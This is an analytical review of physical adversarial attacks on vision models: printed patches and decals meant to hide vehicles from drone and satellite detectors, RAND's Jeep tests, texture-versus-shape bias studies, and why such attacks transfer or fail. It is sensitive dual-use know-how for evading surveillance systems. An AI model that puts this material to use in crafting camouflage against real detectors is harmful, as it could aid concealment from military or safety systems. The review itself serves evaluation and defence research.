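With x = 0.8 and m = 5, an attack that works in 80% of the stretches hides the sign in all five only 33% of the time. Wang and colleagues used a more detailed version of this formula to recalculate the success rate of Eykholt and colleagues' method against a detector whose inner workings the attacker could see. The rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%.

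The formula treats each stretch as independent, which probably makes hiding a sign look harder than it is, because a pattern that works in one stretch is likely to work in the next. Memory can't explain why all the attacks failed, because the only car without it withstood all six patterns tried on it, and the vulnerable car had memory. The cars also travelled at 5 miles per hour, which gave them more time to detect each sign than they would have in normal traffic.

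The car's memory helps an attacker who wants it to report a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. The team calculated that another of the three methods had a 64.2% chance of creating a false sign on unfamiliar models and a 12.4% chance of hiding a real one. The commercial tests covered only hiding, so they give little reassurance about false signs.

### RAND's test with a Jeep

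*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report for the American research organisation RAND, examines these attacks in a military setting. In its scenario, US forces search for a valuable enemy object using software that analyses camera images, radar images and intercepted signals. The enemy tries to make the software miss the object.

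They first measured how much the attacker needs to know. A small network they trained on CIFAR-10 classified 73% of ordinary pictures correctly. An attacker with an exact copy of the network reduced this to 8%. One who guessed the design wrongly and used different training pictures still reduced it to 18%. That last result fits poorly with the team's conclusion that attacks require a lot of knowledge. However, the attacker could edit every pixel, and the team suspects that the two sides' training pictures were unusually similar. A real attacker would have to collect and label pictures like the enemy's, which takes time and money.

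A defender can't rely on keeping its model secret. Swearingen obtained the model from a deployed street camera, and an army may capture a drone with its software intact. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against probably most adversarial attacks on US Air Force systems, but adds that the Air Force's testing can't cover every possible cyber weakness.

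Making a pattern that worked from the air was harder. Zhang and colleagues computed patches with full access to three detectors, and in image files these patches reduced detection almost to zero. They then attached printed patches to a Jeep Wrangler, placed others on the ground along its route, and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet. In their examples from 100 feet, the detectors drew boxes around two objects instead of one, which would do little to hide the Jeep from an analyst. Above about 100 feet, the camera could no longer record the pattern clearly and the patches stopped working. Other overhead tests have had mixed results.

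The team estimates that at realistic surveillance distances, a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field, which would make it useless for a moving vehicle. The estimate also depends on the camera, because a longer lens shows both a truck and the pattern on it in more detail. Even so, the Jeep test suggests that a detector can find a vehicle that appears too small in the image for the pattern to be visible.

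A patch also has to keep working from one frame to the next. Suppose it hides a vehicle in 99% of frames and the camera records 30 frames per second. The detector finds the vehicle in one frame out of 100, or about once every 3.3 seconds. Zhang and colleagues think this is frequent enough for a program to track the vehicle. They acknowledge in a note that the calculation assumes errors in different frames are unrelated. Successive frames of a parked truck are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The estimate is more plausible when the truck or the drone is moving and the view keeps changing.

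Once defenders notice a pattern, they can easily retrain the model on pictures of it, and the attacker then has to repaint. But a successful hiding attack produces no detection for anyone to check, and Zhang and colleagues concede that this puts the defender at a disadvantage.

RAND's *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* concludes that attacks meant to hide objects "pose less risk" to the US military than academic research implies. The report doesn't cover attacks that create false targets, partly because time and resources were limited and partly because its sponsor preferred to focus on hiding.

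### Nets, smoke and static

Even when an adversarial pattern works, armies have simpler alternatives. A net or a smokescreen can hide a truck from human analysts as well as from software, and the crew needn't know which model the enemy uses. Jamming can cut a drone's link to its operator, and a dummy tank can draw fire away from a real one. Decoys and car tyres have served similar purposes in the war in Ukraine.

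Zhang and colleagues tested a cheap way to confuse radar using corner reflectors, metal shapes that send a radar signal back towards its source. In simulated images, placing a one-foot-wide reflector at the centre of each vehicle reduced a detector's mean average precision (AP averaged over the vehicle types) from 57% to 32%. Retraining restored it to 56%, so reflectors could stop working as quickly as computed patterns. Transmitters that add false signals to a radar image can also fool people, and the team sees no point in an attacker using them to fool only the software.

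They also compared simple and computed attacks on software that identifies speakers from recordings. Its accuracy was 82% on the original recordings and 70% after a computed alteration. Adding static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The comparison unfairly favours the simple methods, because the computed attack was meant to fool software that transcribes speech.

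According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than adversarial examples if the attacker has access to it. Gaining that access may be the hardest part of attacking a military network.

The cheaper methods have drawbacks too. Large equipment is hard to cover with nets, smoke clears, and jamming a drone's radio link doesn't stop the drone from recognising targets with onboard software. An army can also combine methods. If it is already painting a truck or printing a camouflage cover, a computed pattern adds little to the cost, and the truck is still camouflaged if the pattern fails to fool the model. The main risk is that a bright pattern makes the truck easier for people to see.

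### How rarely anyone reports a real attack

Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that anyone who studies an attack for security reasons should give at least one realistic example of its use. Researchers usually measure how many altered test pictures a network still classifies correctly, but *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argues that it is unclear what this measure means for vision systems in actual use.

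Sceptics can also point out that reports of real attackers computing gradients are very rare. Apruzzese and colleagues worked with industry and couldn't identify any, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects network intrusions, and cites an argument that the most practical attacks on such software are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model.

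The lack of reports tells us little about whether armies have tried computed patterns. Companies can examine their records after a break-in and may publish what they find, but an army that has fooled an enemy's drones has good reason to keep quiet, and the enemy may never learn what its software missed. The lack of reports also gives no reason to think that any such patterns have worked.

If the zebra stripes on Russian trucks were meant to mislead recognition software, they are consistent with the view that attackers prefer simple methods.

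## The case that texture reliance is overstated or fading

An army that paints stripes on a truck without computing an adversarial pattern is counting on the enemy's software to depend on surface appearance. Some researchers think the best-known experiments exaggerated that dependence. Others think the dependence was real in 2018 networks but that better training has since reduced it.

### How training produces the preference

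Geirhos and colleagues had already used stylised pictures to show that a convolutional network can learn to use shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the part of ordinary training that discourages this. They first checked whether shape is harder to learn than texture, using pictures of a large letter built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of little Ss. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so these designs can learn overall shape when the labels depend on it.

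The team then changed how the training program altered the ImageNet photographs before feeding them to ResNet-50. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colours distorted | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur added | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise added | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops cover at least 64% of the photograph | 48.7% | 73.5% |
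| Alterations applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Distorting colours, blurring and adding noise nearly doubled the shape bias and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Raising the bias above 50% lowered accuracy more. The final network named the shape in 38.3% of the cue-conflict pictures, up from 11.7%, though it named neither the shape nor the texture in about as many.

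The training task and the network's design mattered much less. SimCLR, a method that learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same photograph, gave a shape bias of 37.0%, while ordinary training with labels and the same alterations gave 40.4%. Replacing convolution with attention, the operation that transformers use, gave a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for a matching ResNet-50. Developers could therefore reduce texture bias with fairly little effort by changing how they prepare their training photographs, but models trained with the usual settings will still have it.

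### Shape information inside the network

A network may also hold information that its final answer doesn't reflect. Hermann and colleagues froze the trained networks and taught a simple classifier to identify the shape or texture in cue-conflict pictures from the networks' internal features. Using AlexNet's last convolutional layer, it identified 77.9% of the shapes and 65.6% of the textures, where guessing would give 6.25%. With ResNet-50's, it identified 66.2% of the shapes and 80.9% of the textures. Its accuracy on shapes dropped with later layers, so the last steps before the answer discard some of the shape information the network has extracted.

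Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, tested whether a network trained only to name objects also learns their outlines. They froze a ResNet-50 trained this way and added three small layers that learned to mark which pixels belonged to the object. The overlap with the true outline averaged 79.8%, compared with 82.2% when they trained the whole network for this task and 58.0% when they put the same layers on a network with random weights. Learning to name objects had therefore taught the network most of what it needed to trace them.

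The overlap fell to 45.7% on stylised pictures. When the added layers also had to name each pixel's class, it fell from 61.6% on ordinary photographs to 8.5% on stylised pictures. Islam and colleagues conclude that a network can capture an object's outline without connecting it to the right class. But 45.7% is lower than the random network scored on ordinary photographs, so the frozen network also had trouble finding the outline.

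They also estimated how many of the 2,048 features in ResNet-50's last layers respond to shape. They gave the network pairs of pictures with the same shape and different textures, then pairs with the same texture and different shapes, and measured how closely each feature's responses matched within a pair. The result was 349 features for shape and 692 for texture. These counts are rough, since the same method gives a count of 276 shape features for a BagNet limited to squares nine pixels wide, whose features cannot respond to a whole outline.

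### Three objections to the cue-conflict test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict test made networks look more dependent on texture than they are. Their first objection is that style transfer copies colours and pieces of outline along with texture. A boat rendered in the "texture" of a chair may therefore contain recognisable bits of chair, and a network that answers "chair" could be responding to those bits rather than to texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* shows further examples in which the supposed texture contains the structure of an object.

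Critics also object that in cue-conflict pictures the texture fills the whole image while the shape appears only once, so a network that adds up evidence from every position gets far more for the texture. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed the background texture from these pictures. Shape bias rose consistently across 86 models, by about as much as stylised training raises it on the original pictures. The objection is therefore well supported, and the published shape-bias scores for networks are probably too low.

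The last objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. This is probably a smaller problem, because icons alone would not easily explain how strong the preference was. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shape and name the texture, the participants still chose the shape about 70% of the time, as Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) note in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*

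Even a perfect cue-conflict test would measure only which cue a model follows when shape and texture disagree. A network that could name any object from its shape alone or its texture alone, but always followed texture in a conflict, would have a shape bias of 0%. Yet it could still name every object if all texture were removed. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) draws the same distinction between dominance and reliance. Both matter for camouflage. Distance and haze remove texture, so accuracy then depends on how well the model classifies without it. Paint replaces the texture with a different one, which is closer to a cue conflict.

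### Removing one feature at a time

To measure reliance directly, Burgert and colleagues ran a feature suppression test on 800 photographs from 16 categories. They cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the object's overall shape, or used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt what they call local shape. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

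| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture filter | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 92.6% | 42.3% | 89.7% | 95.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| Vision transformer, ordinary labels | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
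| Vision transformer, CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy when pieces of the image were shuffled, but only about a fifth when a filter smoothed the texture. Shuffling keeps every piece of surface in the picture, so it would hardly affect a network that named objects by texture alone. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this dependence without changing their design.

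However, the photographs were easy to classify. The team had mostly picked those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, and the network only had to choose among 16 broad categories. In a second experiment with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy under the texture filter and 24% under the 6 by 6 shuffle. Shuffling still did more damage than filtering in 88% of the classes, but the loss from filtering was nearly twice as large as on the easy photographs.

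### What the shuffle and the filter remove

"Local shape" is a slightly misleading name for what the 6 by 6 shuffle destroys. The pictures are 224 pixels wide, so each piece is about 37 pixels wide, slightly wider than the squares from which the largest BagNet could correctly classify most ImageNet pictures. An eye or a short stretch of outline can survive inside one piece. The shuffle breaks up larger features and separates neighbouring pieces, so a car's wheel might survive if the car is far away but not if it is close.

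Shuffling the pieces of a picture also creates seams, straight lines where mismatched pieces meet. To measure their effect, the team copied the seams onto unshuffled pictures as thin lines. On an 8 by 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% after a full shuffle. On a 4 by 4 grid, it kept 81% with the lines alone and 55% after a full shuffle. The lines alone caused between two fifths and half as much loss as the full shuffle, although they also interrupt the object's real edges a little. The team didn't run this check on the 6 by 6 grid.

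The improvement from modern training doesn't seem to come from tolerating seams. The modern ResNet-50 kept 55% of its accuracy with the 8 by 8 lines, almost the same as the basic one, but 34% after the full shuffle. Its training may still have given it an advantage, because modern training often blanks out part of a photograph or pastes in part of another, which is good practice for recognising objects from scattered pieces.

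The texture filter is a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. In a greyscale picture, the weight of a neighbour is

w = exp(−d² / 2σₛ²) · exp(−Δ² / 2σ_c²)

where d is its distance from the pixel and Δ is the difference in brightness between the two, while σₛ and σ_c set how quickly the weight falls with each. The team set σ_c to 170 on the scale from 0 to 255. Ignoring distance, a neighbour that differs by 30 has a weight of 0.98, so faint mottling averages out almost completely. A neighbour that differs by 200 has a weight of 0.50, so a strong edge blurs less.

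Each average covers an area only about 12 pixels across, so the middle of a stripe 30 pixels wide keeps its brightness. By the team's own measurements, the filter left 52% of the texture, whereas the 6 by 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape, so comparing the 80% with the 28% is biased against texture. A stronger blur left 35% of the texture, but it also reduced the remaining shape from 80% to 66%. The team reports similar patterns with that blur. It also tried removing two features together, and on ordinary photographs a ResNet-50 did best with only shape left, worse with only texture and very badly with only colour.

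These results refute the strong claim that standard networks identify objects almost entirely by texture. They are less informative about bold paintwork, because the filter would leave broad zebra stripes largely intact on a truck that fills enough of the picture, and because smoothing a surface does not test the effect of covering it with an unfamiliar pattern.

### Pictures taken from above

The same team trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five collections of high-resolution aerial and satellite pictures and repeated the tests. Filtering texture and removing colour did substantially more damage than they had on ordinary photographs, and shuffling did less.

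The classes in this experiment are mostly types of land cover or land use, such as farmland, beaches and residential areas. A field still looks like a field after the image is cut into squares and shuffled, but shuffling scatters the parts of a truck, and a detector has to draw a box around it. The experiment therefore shows that networks rely on texture and colour when these define the classes, but it doesn't show how a vehicle detector on a drone would behave on the same pictures.

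Training from scratch also exaggerates the effect somewhat, since developers often start from a network already trained on ImageNet. When Burgert and colleagues started from such a network, removing texture or colour caused up to 20% less degradation and shuffling caused up to 7% more, but the overall pattern remained.

### Larger models and training with language

If texture bias comes from the training data, much more data might reduce it. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, a Google vision transformer with 22 billion weights, trained on about 4 billion images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. That was the highest score recorded for a vision model at the time, and not far below the 96% for people. Both the network and its training set were unusually large, so the score alone doesn't show which of them raised it.

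At two bytes per weight, ViT-22B needs about 44 gigabytes of memory, far too much for a small drone. Its developers used distillation to train smaller transformers to copy its outputs. One reached 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 86.7% for the best earlier network of the same design. The developers did not report the smaller models' shape bias, so it is unclear whether the preference for shape survives distillation.

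Vision-language models, which join an image encoder to a language model and answer questions about pictures, fall in between. Gavrikov and colleagues asked such models which of 16 categories best described each cue-conflict picture, and found shape biases from 53% to 74%. CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder inside many of them, scores about 60% without a language model, so most of the improvement over ResNet-50's 22% must come from the encoder's training. The models in the study, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, are now long out of date.

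They also tried to change the preference by rewording the question, for instance by telling the model to identify the main shape. A program that automatically searched for effective wordings moved the shape preference of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49% and 72% with little change in accuracy. Information about both shape and texture must therefore reach the language model, which then bases its answer on one of them with near certainty. Wordings that favoured texture usually had more effect than those that favoured shape, so an operator could not rely on a prompt to make such a model ignore paint. The program chose its wordings using the test pictures, so the range might be narrower on new ones.

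In 2026, Gowda, Jain and colleagues, in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, found a way to use language in training without making the finished network any larger. A frozen language model converts a short description of each class into a list of numbers. The training program compares every pair of pictures in a batch and adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

L = L_cls + λ · (1/N²) · ‖S_v − S_l‖²

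L_cls is the ordinary classification loss and N is the number of pictures in the batch. S_v holds the similarity of each pair of pictures according to the vision network, and S_l holds the similarity of their class descriptions. The last factor sums the squared differences between S_v and S_l, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For example, if the descriptions of a bus and a truck are similar, the penalty pushes the network to give buses and trucks similar features.

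Networks trained this way classified images by shape much more often on a small cue-conflict set. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the method raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 71.5% to 80.6%, but a transformer's only from 54.8% to 56.2%. Because the penalty applies only during training, the method could suit a small onboard model, though the team tested only classifiers.

### The same pieces in a different order

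A higher shape bias can mean that a network has become better at recognising shape or merely worse at recognising texture. Doshi and colleagues designed a test that avoids this ambiguity. They made pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. An image generator produced both pictures at once. At each step, it computed one correction to make the pieces look more like a wolf in the first arrangement and another to make them look more like an elephant in the second, then combined the two.

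A model passes a pair only if it names both animals correctly from nine kinds, so guessing would succeed about once in 81 pairs. BagNets, which can use only small squares of the image, passed between one and four of the 72 pairs. This suggests that clues at the joins between pieces are not enough to pass.

| Model | Pairs passed, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 12 |
| Vision transformer ViT-B/16, ordinary labels | 17 |
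| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels or captions | 44 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on captions | 56 |

The two ViT-B/16 networks have the same basic design and almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.4% with ordinary labels and 75.0% with captions. Their scores here differ by a factor of more than three, so training matters a great deal even at a fixed size. DINOv2's score shows that captions aren't essential. The pass mark is strict, so ResNet-50's result doesn't mean it ignores the arrangement of parts. A network that named each picture correctly 41% of the time, with errors falling at random, would also pass about 12 pairs.

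DINOv2 needs to compare distant parts of the picture to do well. The score dropped sharply when the team let each tile in a middle layer use information only from tiles within one or two steps of it, but barely changed when each tile could use only tiles further away.

Stylised training and training on adversarial examples both raise shape bias, but had little or no effect on this test. Some networks with a high shape bias therefore still can't recognise an object from the arrangement of its parts. The test uses only painted animals from one image generator, and rigid vehicles might give different results.

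### Which models still rely on texture

Texture reliance has faded most in large transformers and in those trained on captions. It persists in convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training, such as the ResNet-34 that Kihara and colleagues tested in 2026. Transformers trained on ordinary labels perform well without texture but, judging by the anagram results, are still poor at combining parts into a whole.

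Small networks are the most likely to run on a drone, but there is little evidence about them. The smallest in the suppression tests was MobileNetV3, which was designed for phones and has 5.4 million weights. It came last of the twelve networks on all four alterations, keeping 76% of its accuracy under the texture filter and 86% in greyscale. EfficientNetV2, which has more than four times as many weights and a similar training recipe, kept 90% and 96%. This suggests that size matters, though the two designs also differ in other ways. Better training also helps, as the two versions of ResNet-50 show, and a developer limited to a small network could still use it. None of these teams ran a feature suppression test on an object detector, so the evidence on small onboard models comes only from classifiers.

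## Do attacks survive printing, distance and an unknown model?

Sceptics and those who see a practical threat disagree first about what happens to a pattern after an attacker computes it. Printing, distance and the camera all change the pattern, and the attacker may never have seen the model that receives the image. Most published success rates come from tests that leave out at least one of these conditions.

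### What a fair test needs

A printed sheet on a car's roof hides part of the roof and looks odd whatever is printed on it. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that random patches alone caused some detection errors in a driving simulator. A fair test therefore includes a control object of the same size as the patch but without its computed pattern.

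Results from Woo and Lee suggest that random pixels can produce much of the effect of a computed patch. They pasted patches into overhead photographs of cars and ran a version of YOLOv3 trained on overhead images. Its mean average precision was 56.2% on the untouched photographs, 20.0% with random pixels on the car roofs and 6.0% with computed patches there. Random pixels therefore account for 36 of the 50 points lost. With strips on the ground on three sides of each car, random pixels lowered precision by 29 points and computed patterns lowered it by another 20.

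Woo and Lee conclude that the computed patterns caused most of the damage. By this measure, they did so only in a third arrangement, with strips on two sides. But they caused most of the drop in the detector's confidence in all three arrangements. Computed roof patches, for example, lowered the objectness scores by an average of 73%, and random ones by 29%.

A fair test also needs real photographs. When researchers paste a patch into an image, it often keeps facing the camera, whereas a real patch looks narrower as the camera moves to the side. Yuan and Zhang compared 3D reconstructions and pasted patches with photographs of printed patches in seven real scenes. The overall success rate agreed with the photographs to 99.3% for the reconstructions and 93.5% for pasted patches. But 93.5% is an average, and in close views from the side, pasting predicted high success where the printed patch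 almost never worked.

Researchers have proposed reporting an "operational envelope", the set of camera positions, distances and lens settings at which a patch works. A single success rate depends heavily on which views the test includes. A patch that works in every view up to 10 metres and in none beyond would score 100% in a test that stopped at 10 metres, but 20% in one with views spread evenly out to 50 metres.

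The test should also include models that the attacker did not use to compute the pattern, and enough independent trials to tell a weak attack from one that has no effect.

### A decal for the roof

Shrestha and colleagues ran an unusually well-controlled study of patterns seen from above. They placed decals two metres wide on simulated vehicles, then printed some for model cars. When they printed a chart of 216 colours, the colours came out 46% less vivid on average than requested. They computed one decal from the colours the printer had produced and another from an evenly spaced set of screen colours. They kept 17 other settings the same and repeated each computation three times.

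They tested the decals on 2,534 simulated views of a box truck and two pickups, under thirteen conditions: six segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image; three text prompts given to CLIPSeg, a segmentation model that marks whatever the user describes; and four object detectors. With one of the prompts, CLIPSeg never detected a vehicle properly, even without a decal, so only the other twelve conditions gave results.

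An attack counted as a success if the model detected the vehicle without the decal but not with it. The control was an ordinary cargo marking of the same size. The table gives success rates for one run of the decal in printable colours.

| Model | Computed decal | Control |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3, segmentation | 76.8% | 17.3% |
| SegFormer-B0, segmentation (used to compute the decal) | 12.7% | 0.1% |
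| SegFormer-B2, segmentation | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| CLIPSeg, prompt "a car" | 43.3% | 32.6% |
| RetinaNet, detector (used to compute the decal) | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Faster R-CNN, detector | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| FCOS, detector | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| YOLOv8n, detector | 4.1% | 3.7% |

The computed decals barely hid vehicles from the detectors. With either set of colours, they beat the control by at most 2.6 percentage points, against YOLOv8n. The attacker had full access to RetinaNet and still gained less than two points, so an unknown model can't fully explain the weak results. The high rate for DeepLabv3 is less impressive than it looks, because that model found only 27% of the vehicles even when they had no decal.

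The computed decal's advantage also depends on the control. The decal hid vehicles from SegFormer-B0 almost 13 percentage points more often than the cargo marking did, but only 4.5 points more often than a plain grey square, which hid them in 8.2% of cases. The marking may have been too easy to beat, because it gave the model extra evidence of a vehicle. On the box truck, it improved the predicted outline in 98% of the views that the team could attack.

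The results are weak partly because a single decal has to work on every vehicle. Shrestha and colleagues also computed a separate decal for each of 24 overhead views, with no limit on its colours. These decals succeeded every time and removed 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area they covered. A single decal for all the vehicles, also with unlimited colours, removed only 6.5%, and the printable version removed 3.0%. A picture in which a small patch makes a whole truck vanish may therefore show a pattern computed for that image alone.

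### Which colours the printer can make

Limiting the decal to printable colours raised its average success rate over three runs from 65.5% to 77.5% against DeepLabv3, but lowered it from 55.3% to 43.4% against CLIPSeg. Duller or fewer colours may push the program towards simple patterns that a distant camera can still record, which could explain the increase. The team tested this explanation by computing eleven more decals with other sets of colours and measuring their success against SegFormer-B0.

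The results did not support the explanation. Making the eight printable colours up to almost twice as vivid left the success rate between 14% and 15%, though halving their vividness reduced it to 10.3%. Using 3 to 32 colours gave rates between 10.7% and 15.1%, with no trend. Hue mattered more, since three sets of eight colours with random hues but about the same lightness and saturation as the printer's gave rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%.

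Repeated runs with the same colours had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so only the 3.5% stands out clearly. The team computed each of these decals only once, tested them on one model, and doesn't know why some hues work better than others. An attacker who checks only that a printer can reproduce the colours may still pick a poor set.

### How much detail reaches the camera

Distance limits the detail in a pattern more predictably. Shrestha and colleagues calculate the number of pattern cells that fall within one pixel, along each direction, as

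ρ = R × g / s

where R is the number of cells across the decal, s is its width in metres and g is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Their decal has 256 cells across 2 metres, and each pixel covers 0.056 metres, so

ρ = 256 × 0.056 / 2 = 7.2.

Each pixel therefore blends a block of about 7 by 7 cells, or roughly 50 cells. If half are black and half are white, the pixel is the same grey however they are arranged.

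For the simulated camera, g is the height divided by 711, so 0.056 metres per pixel corresponds to a height of about 40 metres. At 20 metres, each pixel spans 3.6 cells in each direction and the decal is 71 pixels wide. At 60 metres, each pixel spans 10.8 cells and the decal is 24 pixels wide. Height affects the detail here only by changing g. A lens with three times the focal length would give the same detail at 120 metres as this one does at 40, so a range in metres is of little use without the camera's details.

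In simulated views from almost directly overhead, success against SegFormer-B0 fell quickly with height.

| Camera height | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 19 to 30 m | 69.1% |
| 30 to 40 m | 18.2% |
| 40 to 50 m | 6.7% |
| 50 to 63 m | 3.6% |

Each row is based on only 55 to 68 views of the same three vehicles, but the decline with height is steep. Loss of detail probably doesn't explain all of it, because the program had already smoothed away any detail too fine for a camera to resolve from about 40 metres, and most of the decline came below that height. Success also fell with viewing angle, from 28.9% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees.

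An attacker can adapt to blur by using coarser patterns. Woo and Lee varied the penalty for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. With no penalty, their ground strips lowered objectness by 33%. A moderate penalty increased the reduction to 81%, but a very strong one turned the strips almost a single colour, and the reduction fell to 47%.

### The Jeep and the wrong scale

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) filmed 22 drone videos in the Californian desert and found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended. Their paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, evidently describes the Jeep test behind RAND's operational argument, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

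Scale is a more likely cause of the failure than printing alone. The printed patches produced many false detections when the team photographed them close up with a phone, and a patch also worked when the team pasted it into the desert footage. One patch came from satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres, so its width of 160 pixels represented 48 metres on the ground. The team printed its largest patches 1.2 metres wide. In one digital example, the patch stopped working when the team shrank it to 89.5% of its original size.

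Expectation over transformation is the usual remedy for this, but the team used it for only one of its eight patches, over sizes from half to double the original, and that patch did no better. The test is good evidence that a patch made for one scale fails at a very different one, but much weaker evidence that patterns computed for the right camera and height would fail. The team also gives no success rates for the videos.

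A patch can sharply lower a detector's score on image files without hiding many vehicles. In Hartnett and colleagues' digital tests, their larger patch cut a Humvee detector's mean average precision from 71% to 2%, while random pixels left it at 71%. But the detector's average recall, the share of real vehicles it found, fell only from 77% to 73%. The patch had filled the images with false detections, which might waste an analyst's time but wouldn't conceal a vehicle.

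### Printed trials

Shrestha and colleagues stuck their printed decal to two die-cast model vehicles and took pairs of photographs from the same position, with and without it. A small car near the camera can look the same size as a real one far away, so they calculated an equivalent height from the model's known length and its length in pixels. Of the 24 pairs, 21 fell within the simulated range of heights. RetinaNet detected the vehicle in both photographs in all of these 21 pairs.

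No successes in 21 trials doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the decal succeeds with probability p, the chance of 21 independent failures is (1 − p)²¹. The largest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133.

The trials are therefore compatible with any rate up to 13.3%, including the 12.1% that the team gives for near-overhead views in simulation. This limit may be too low, because the 21 pairs came from seven camera positions, and photographs from the same position tend to succeed or fail together. If each position counts as one independent trial, the formula gives a limit of 35%.

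The attack succeeded only once in the session, in a pair that the team excluded because its equivalent height was below the simulated range. The detector's confidence fell from 0.57 to 0.36. This fits the simulated effect of height, but one photograph isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

The printed trials also could not test the models against which the simulation had predicted the most success. The segmentation model outlined the toy vehicles well enough for an attack to be tested in only 5 of the 24 clean photographs. That left only the detector, against which the computed decal had done barely better than the control in simulation.

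Attacks worked better in tests on full-sized cars. Woo and Lee report that strips on the ground around a car worked best in image files, but patches on the roof worked better outdoors. Two cars kept 43% and 75% of their objectness scores with the strips, and 20% to 34% with the roof patches. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips lose their effect if they are slightly misplaced or the viewpoint changes, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

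Woo and Lee took these outdoor measurements from Du and colleagues, whom they credit. The patches clearly lowered the detector's scores, so the measurements don't support Shrestha and colleagues, who cite Woo and Lee as independent evidence for their own failure to fool the detector. But the outdoor trials had no printed control. In Du and colleagues' image files of a car park, random roof patches alone lowered the scores by 51%, so the pattern may account for only part of the drop outdoors.

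It is also unclear whether simulating rain, snow and fog while computing a patch makes the patch more effective. Woo and Lee conclude that it doesn't. Patches made this way lowered objectness less than patches made without simulated weather, but they reduced mean average precision more in every arrangement.

### Why a pattern can fool a model it wasn't made for

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that attacks transfer because models trained for the same task learn similar weights. The imaginary truck classifier from earlier shows how this could work. The attacker changed each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01, in the direction set by the sign of its weight, and lowered the truck's score by 1. Suppose a second model has weights of the same size, but their signs match the first model's at only 60% of the pixels. The 6,000 matching changes lower the second model's truck score by 0.6 and the other 4,000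 raise it by 0.4, so the score still falls by 0.2.

Together, the changes lower the second model's score for a truck by 0.2, from 0.6 to 0.4, so the model still recognises it. If the attacker makes every change four times as large, the score falls to −0.2 and the attack succeeds. This fits the early finding that digit images altered for one network fooled another much more often when the changes were larger.

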